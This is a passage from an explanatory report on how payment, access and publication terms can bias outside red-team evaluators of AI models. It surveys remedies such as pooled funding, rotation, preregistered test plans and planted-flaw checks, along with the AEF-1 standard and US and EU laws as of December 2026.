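Differences in remit, such as SecureBio's focus on biology, explain other gaps between evaluators' findings. None of this rules out incentive bias, because incentives can affect an evaluator's effort, scoring and access. The evaluators with the most access are often the developer's own employees, who also have the most to lose from a bad result, so comparing them with outsiders mixes the benefit of access with any harm from loyalty. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar problem, because each company evaluated the other's models with tests it had developed on its own.

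### Counting the failures that both evaluators missed

Researchers can roughly estimate how many failures two evaluators both missed from the overlap between their findings. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one red team finds 40 failures in a model, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the failures, the first team found 40% of the total. Its 40 findings then imply a total of 100:

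estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 of an estimated 100 failures, so about 42 remain unseen. With only 12 shared findings, chance alone could easily move the estimated total by 35 in either direction.

The method assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the first team found it. Let a and b be the shares of all failures that the first and second teams find, and let c be the share that both find. The estimate will be close to the true total multiplied by ab/c, so it is right when c equals ab, which is what independent searches would produce.

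Incentives can make the teams' findings overlap more or less than this assumption implies. Suppose the true total is 100, and the teams again find 40 and 30. One team sells a filter for harmful requests and concentrates on those, while the other works for corporate customers and concentrates on data leaks. If only six findings overlap, the estimate is 40 × 30 / 6 = 200, twice the true number.

The estimate of the total number of failures is too low if both teams avoid the same places. Suppose 40 of the 100 failures involve the developer's training records, and neither team asks for them because both want to be invited back. If the teams search the other 60 independently and find 40 and 30, about 20 will overlap, which gives an estimate of 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they have found 50 failures, so they would conclude that only ten remain when 50 do. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous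 than one that is too high because it makes the search look nearly complete.

A low estimate doesn't prove that incentives affected the findings, since two honest teams' findings will also overlap heavily if some failures are much easier to find than others. The teams must also agree on when two findings are the same failure, which is difficult with jailbreaks that differ by a few words. The method can't be applied to the work of the four firms that looked for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra, because they found none that counted.

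### An experiment to isolate incentives

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by planting the flaws themselves. They might train several copies of an openly available model to have 20 known flaws each, of varying severity, and leave other copies without planted flaws to measure false alarms. They would recruit experienced red teamers, match them by score on a qualifying test, and give them all the same tools, information and hours.

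They would then randomly assign each tester one of two payment terms and one of two publication terms:

| | Client must approve the report | Tester publishes freely |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays and decides whether to rehire | Group A | Group B |
| Independent fund pays the same fee, with no further work | Group C | Group D |

Comparing groups A and B with C and D would show the effect of payment, and comparing A and C with B and D would show the effect of the publication terms. The Gujarat trial couldn't separate the effects of its reforms this way. Software would save every prompt and answer, so graders who didn't know a tester's group could check which flaws appeared on screen. That would help distinguish testers who never found a flaw from those who saw it and left it out of their report.

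If testers who wanted to be rehired, or who needed approval, reported a smaller share of the planted flaws than other testers, that would support incentive bias. The bias would be in recognizing or reporting flaws if they triggered as many as the others did, while triggering fewer would mean they had searched less well. A gap that included the most serious flaws would be more worrying than one confined to minor flaws.

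If testers' success rates typically vary by about 20 percentage points around the average, an experiment with about 126 testers would have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of either payment or publication terms. That is slightly more people than the 108 experts in Murrie's courtroom study. Finding no significant difference would be strong evidence against the bias only if the whole range of plausible effects lay close to zero. Narrowing that range to three points either side of the estimate would take nearly 700 testers.

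Even then, the experiment could understate the bias in real work, where a tester might lose years of access rather than one contract. Random assignment would also remove the developer's power to choose a lenient evaluator. The researchers could study that choice separately by letting clients read the testers' first reports and choose whom to hire for a second round. If clients favored testers who had reported fewer of the planted flaws, the second round's findings could be more lenient even if no tester had changed how they worked.

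## Designs that reduce the bias

A remedy for incentive bias helps only at the stage of the evaluation it changes. For example, paying a red team from a neutral fund doesn't stop a developer from blocking the report, and a right to publish doesn't help if the team stopped testing too early. Researchers and advocates have proposed remedies for nearly every stage, but nobody has tried a complete set of them on AI, so most of the evidence for individual remedies comes from other fields.

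### Who picks the evaluator and who pays

Kalkar and colleagues published the most detailed plan in November 2026. A law would require AI developers to pay fees into a common fund before testing began, with larger fees for more complicated jobs. An administrator independent of developers and evaluators would choose the evaluator for each job and pay it from the fund. A developer that disliked last year's report would still owe its fee and couldn't choose a more lenient evaluator this year.

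Evaluators would compete for jobs by submitting test plans. The administrator would first reject bids from evaluators that lacked the necessary skill, staff or security, and compare prices only among the rest. Choosing mainly on price would be risky, as Gujarat's underpriced audits showed.

A developer could object to an assignment only by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in the evaluator's qualifications. An unrestricted veto would give the developer back much of its power to choose its evaluator. Researchers who submitted papers to PLOS ONE seemed to know which reviewers to avoid, and developers may have similar knowledge about evaluators.

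Under the same plan, the administrator would pay the evaluator in stages, as it finished collecting data, delivered evidence that others could inspect, and submitted its assessment. The evaluator would earn nothing extra for a clean report or for finding more failures, which avoids the temptation to over-report that bounties create. But a fixed payment also gives it no financial reason to keep searching, so someone has to check how thoroughly it searched.

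The best evidence for this plan is the Gujarat trial, although it tested assignment and central payment only together with other reforms. American accounting is only a partial precedent, because listed companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors but still hire and pay the auditors themselves.

Voluntary schemes could start sooner than mandatory ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to jobs, using fees from companies that opt in. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could start a pooled fund. But a developer could leave a voluntary scheme after a bad report. If five companies contributed equally, one departure would cost the fund a fifth of its income,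 which could make its managers reluctant to upset developers.

Putting the money in a trust helps only partly. Meta initially gave $130 million to a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. Meta can't take that money back, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on the company to top up the trust.

A compulsory fund has a different weakness, because whoever controls the administrator gains the influence that developers lose. A government could steer work toward evaluators who shared its views. The Federation of American Scientists warns of growing partisan influence on American agencies, which is a problem for a proposal that relies on a federal clearinghouse. Kalkar and colleagues would let a nongovernmental body oversee the system, but most of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet.

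Even a neutral administrator can choose only among the evaluators who apply. If a company's harshest critics don't apply, the pool will lean toward people who are comfortable with that company.

### Rotation and other business

Regularly replacing evaluators gives each one less to gain from pleasing a developer, since it will soon lose the work anyway. A new evaluator also has no earlier judgments to defend.

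Evidence from other industries suggests that rotating evaluators has limited benefit. Rating agencies are more generous to long-standing clients, which is a reason to limit the length of such relationships. But Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a plant, and false reports were still common. An auditor who had to leave one plant could use a reputation for leniency to win work at another. Rotation should therefore work better when developers don't choose the replacement.

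The main drawback of rotating evaluation teams is that each departing team takes its knowledge of the developer's systems with it. METR's study at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks. If a new team needed three weeks to learn how the company stored its data and trained its models, it would lose more than a quarter of that time. Each rotation also exposes the company's secrets to more outsiders. One compromise would be to keep two teams and replace one at a time. The remaining team could then brief the newcomers, though it might also pass on its blind spots.

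A ban on selling other services addresses a different incentive. Kalkar and colleagues would stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they test, much as American law has restricted what auditors can sell to their audit clients since 2002. The AI Evaluator Forum goes further in its letter, saying embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the company. Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture the day the letter appeared. Accenture seems to clearly fail this condition, given its other business with Anthropic.

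The ban would exclude some of the few firms that could quickly train hundreds of evaluators. It also wouldn't stop a security company that sold nothing to the tested developer from publishing alarming results to sell filters to everyone else.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and evaluators. These make a job at the developer less tempting to someone who is testing its model. But because the field is small, they could also keep some of the people who know the most about these models out of work they do well. The paper also calls for standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for the evaluator who asks for the least.

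### AEF-1 and its critics

Until someone sets up a neutral fund, developers will mostly keep choosing their own evaluators. AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, is meant to protect evaluations done under that arrangement. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR used the standard's checklist for its Frontier Risk Report.

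Under AEF-1, the developer may not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter adds conditions for embedded work, including full editorial control for the evaluator. This mainly protects the reporting rate, because the evaluator doesn't have to soften its conclusions to get them published. The ban on payment that depends on the findings, like OpenAI's similar rule, still lets the evaluator hope for another contract. Disclosure doesn't change the incentives, but it helps readers decide how far to trust the result.

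The letter also asks developers to let evaluators communicate promptly with the company's board, without managers filtering what they say. An evaluator could then warn the directors about a failure even if the details were too dangerous to publish. Directors also serve the company's interests, but they may be less attached to a launch date than the managers who set it.

After Bak-Coleman criticized the Forum's ties to AI companies in November, people involved with the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1, a 19-page standard. Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and found several loopholes.

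The checklist's question about jobs covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to start next month, can truthfully answer no. METR's assessment of Anthropic recorded a "No" on this question, although one member of the team had discussed a job with the company. A former OpenAI employee also worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist doesn't mention that. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

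Another loophole is that AEF-1 bars the developer whose system is under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. The evaluator would only have to disclose any shares the competitor holds in it. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, though nothing public shows that Anthropic controls the company. Two American heart associations are stricter about such ties when they write medical guidelines. They let an expert with ties to a competing drug's maker join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

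In the Forum's defense, AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could cover a recent job or a pending offer, even though the checklist has no question about either. METR disclosed the job offer elsewhere in the same assessment, so the harm was smaller than the "No" suggests. But a general duty relies on evaluators to recognize their own conflicts. A few specific questions about the past four years and any current job talks would add almost no work.

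Of Bak-Coleman's objections, the one about future access is the hardest to answer, because no checklist can remove an evaluator's need to stay on good terms with the developer. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection against retaliation, but a developer can decline to renew an arrangement without giving a reason.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a stronger remedy, in which an arbitrator would make a binding decision on whether a developer must provide information it has refused to share. An evaluator that still couldn't get what it needed could report, as a valid result, that there was too little evidence to judge. A developer could then no longer get a clean report by withholding evidence. The arrangement would need legal backing, because a developer that can end the evaluation can also ignore the arbitrator.

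### Plans fixed before testing

An evaluator who decides what to measure after seeing the results can choose measures that suit the client, often without noticing. The remedy is to write the plan first. Kalkar and colleagues propose that before starting, evaluators record the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion, and that they explain any later changes.

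Before testing begins, a red team can decide which kinds of attack to try, the minimum time to spend on each, and what will count as a failure. It can't list every attack in advance, because its next attack depends on how the model responded to the last one. For an AI agent that handles email, the plan might set aside at least 30 hours for long conversations and count any message that leaks a customer's private data as a serious failure, even if it happens only once in 50 attempts. Once the plan is on file, neither the team nor the developer can quietly decide that one leak in 50 is acceptable.

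In the earlier example of a company comparing two equally good drugs on 25 measures, naming a single measure in advance would cut the chance of a favorable fluke from 47% to 2.5%.

Medicine also provides some evidence. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment worked, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcomes in advance. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

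A fixed plan can make a team ignore something odd that it notices during testing. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore allow further exploration, as long as the report kept those findings separate from the results of the planned tests. A developer who sees the plan early could also train the model to resist exactly those attacks. To avoid this, the evaluator could give the plan to an outside body and show the developer only the parts needed to arrange access.

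A plan fixed in advance can still be unfair. CAISI's commitment to its benchmarks for DeepSeek's V4 Pro had the same limit. Someone with no stake in the result therefore has to judge the plan itself.

### Second teams and planted flaws

A second red team can rerun the first team's saved attacks to check whether the reported failures are real. To find what the first team missed, it has to search again. It could reduce the work by searching only a random sample of the areas that the first team had declared free of failures.

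Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for such work from a protected reserve, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto the work. An oversight body would also review a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones, and ones that had drawn credible complaints. Evaluators with serious or repeated problems would stop getting new work and might lose their license.

Random checks make leniency riskier. In the earlier example of an evaluator with a $1 million client, leniency was worthwhile only if the chance of discovery was below 5%. Suppose an overseer checks one in five evaluations at random, and checking a lenient report exposes the leniency half the time. The chance of discovery is then 10%, so leniency is no longer worth the risk. Checks won't deter evaluators who don't realize they are being lenient, but they can still show those evaluators what they missed.

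The second team needs access to the version of the model that the first team tested. Developers change their models often, so a rule would have to require them to keep a copy. Otherwise a developer could fix a failure between the two searches, and nobody could tell whether the first team had overlooked it.

Planting known flaws in a model can measure an evaluator's detection rate. Kalkar and colleagues recommend borrowing the practice from forensic laboratories, which sometimes slip test samples into routine work without telling the staff. A trusted outsider could add the flaws to a copy of a model and send it to a red team as an ordinary job. This would be a regular check on working evaluators, unlike the proposed experiment, which would test how payment and publication terms affect them.

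A single test would give only a rough estimate of how many flaws a team catches. If the team finds six of ten planted flaws, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. If it finds 60 of 100 over several jobs, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%, and a reader could judge much better how far to trust the team's next clean report.

The method is expensive because skilled testers spend days finding flaws that somebody already knows about. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the team look better than it is. If the developer helps make the altered model, its staff must not warn the testers, who may work in the same office.

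### Several evaluators and agreed tests

A developer that hires three evaluators can't advertise only the most favorable report if it has to publish all three. If each evaluator has the neutral evaluator's rates from the earlier table and their errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one report on a flawed model will reveal the flaw. False alarms also become more common, because a sound model would have a 14% chance of getting at least one adverse report.

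In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several evaluators with different expertise, and to encourage them to say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. This puts pressure on a lenient evaluator, since another evaluator may publish what it left out. But having several evaluators won't help with subjects they all avoid. Each additional team also needs staff time and secure access to the developer's systems.

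Evaluators who disagree because they ran different tests can agree on a test before either side knows the result. Psychologists call this adversarial collaboration. Each side writes down what it expects and what would count against its view, and the two often ask a neutral third person to run the study. In 2001, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman used this method to try to settle a dispute about errors in reasoning, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter. The experiments answered some of their questions, but the two still disagreed about what the results meant.

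An agreed test would have been useful in the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company could have written half the tasks, and they could have agreed on the scoring in advance. The same approach might have helped METR and Anthropic in their disagreement over the acceleration threshold.

Opponents can still agree to leave out a weakness that their models share, so a third party should be able to add tests that neither side asked for. The negotiations may also continue until after the model is on sale.

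### The law in December 2026

American states have begun to regulate evaluators, though mostly without changing who hires them. Several of the laws use the term "independent verification organization" for an outside evaluator that the government has approved. The table shows what each measure requires.

| Measure | Status | Is evaluation required? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
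| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No | The developer, if it wants one | The developer may pay market rates |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, a yearly audit from 2028 | The developer | The developer, in practice |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No, a voluntary pilot | The state approves up to five; choice among them not stated | Not stated |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Provides for audits twice a year | CAISI licenses evaluators; choice among them not stated | Not stated |
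| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, twice a year for very large developers | The Commerce Department licenses evaluators; choice among them not stated | Not stated |
| EU code of practice | In effect for companies that sign it | Yes, with exceptions | The developer | The developer, in practice |

The entries for Connecticut and the two federal proposals are based on the summary by Kalkar and colleagues, which doesn't mention a rule on payment. Licensing can keep out evaluators who are incompetent or openly compromised. But if developers can choose from a list of licensed evaluators, they can still choose the most lenient one.

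California's law has the most detailed published rules on independence. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for approving evaluators. The criteria must cover conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. An approved evaluator may take money from that company, but not on terms that depend on the results. The evaluator must also report changes in its funding that affect its independence.

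However, nobody has to hire one of these evaluators. An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission and had the state develop minimum safety standards. According to BSA, a software industry group, amendments in August removed both and made clear that evaluation was optional. BSA still had significant concerns about the bill. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and a companion law, AB 1405. From 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits for compliance with state law.

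SB 813 may encourage developers to seek evaluations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit under the law's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. Connecticut's pilot also offers companies some support in civil cases. These incentives could lead to more testing, but they also make a clean report more valuable to developers, which gives them more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

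Illinois requires an outside auditor to check each year whether a large AI developer has complied with the state's AI law and whether its internal controls work, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The requirement covers companies that train the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois does not require a red-team test, so an auditor could apparently confirm that a company had followed its testing procedures without trying to break the model.

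Illinois requires the auditor to be free of specified conflicts of interest, but the developer hires the auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to please its client. The state's publication rules are stronger. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and send the report itself to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can then check whether the public summary is fair.

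A law can also set its threshold for action so high that most findings have no effect. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Rare disasters deserve special rules, but an evaluator could find many serious failures below that threshold.

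Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, but it lets each company appoint its own evaluators. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives companies a reason not to search hard. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be.

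### One model under two sets of terms

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that reads and acts on customers' email. The agent has 20 serious failures. A tester could find 15 of them by attacking the finished agent, but the other five are visible only in its training records.

Under terms like those common today, the developer hires a red team it has used before. The combined design uses a compulsory fund, two teams and the other safeguards described above.

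| Stage | Present terms | Combined design | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The developer picks a familiar firm | An administrator assigns two teams | Some critics won't apply, and the administrator may have favorites |
| Payment | A fee, with hope of repeat work | A fixed fee from a compulsory fund | Testers may still want a job at the developer |
| Access | Ten days with the finished agent | Twenty days, with an arbitrator for disputes | Teams may not ask for records they expect a fight over |
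| Search | The team stops when it likes | A minimum plan, random rechecks and occasional planted flaws | Both teams may have the same blind spots |
| Threshold | The team and developer discuss severity afterwards | The plan defines a serious failure in advance | The definition itself may be too lenient |
| Publication | The developer approves the report | Both teams publish, with limited redactions | Redactions can hide the evidence for a conclusion |

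Suppose that under the present terms, the team finds eight of the 15 failures it could discover. It drops three after the developer argues they are minor, so five reach the public.

Suppose each team in the combined design finds 60% of the 15 failures and reports 95% of what it finds. Each failure then has a 57% chance of appearing in a given team's report. If the teams work independently, it has an 82% chance of appearing in at least one report, so about 12 of the 15 become public. These numbers are illustrative. If the teams had similar habits and missed many of the same failures, the total would be lower.

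The combined design uses 40 team-days instead of 10, not counting rechecks, planted flaws or the administrator. It also takes longer, and its 20 working days would fill nearly half the average time between model releases at leading companies, which Kalkar and colleagues cite as about two months. Developers would probably press for exemptions for small updates, and someone would have to decide which updates qualified.

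The five failures in the training records would stay hidden under either set of terms unless somebody asked for the records. If the teams asked, the arbitrator ordered the developer to hand over the records, and the teams searched them equally well, the expected number of published failures would rise from about 12 to about 16.
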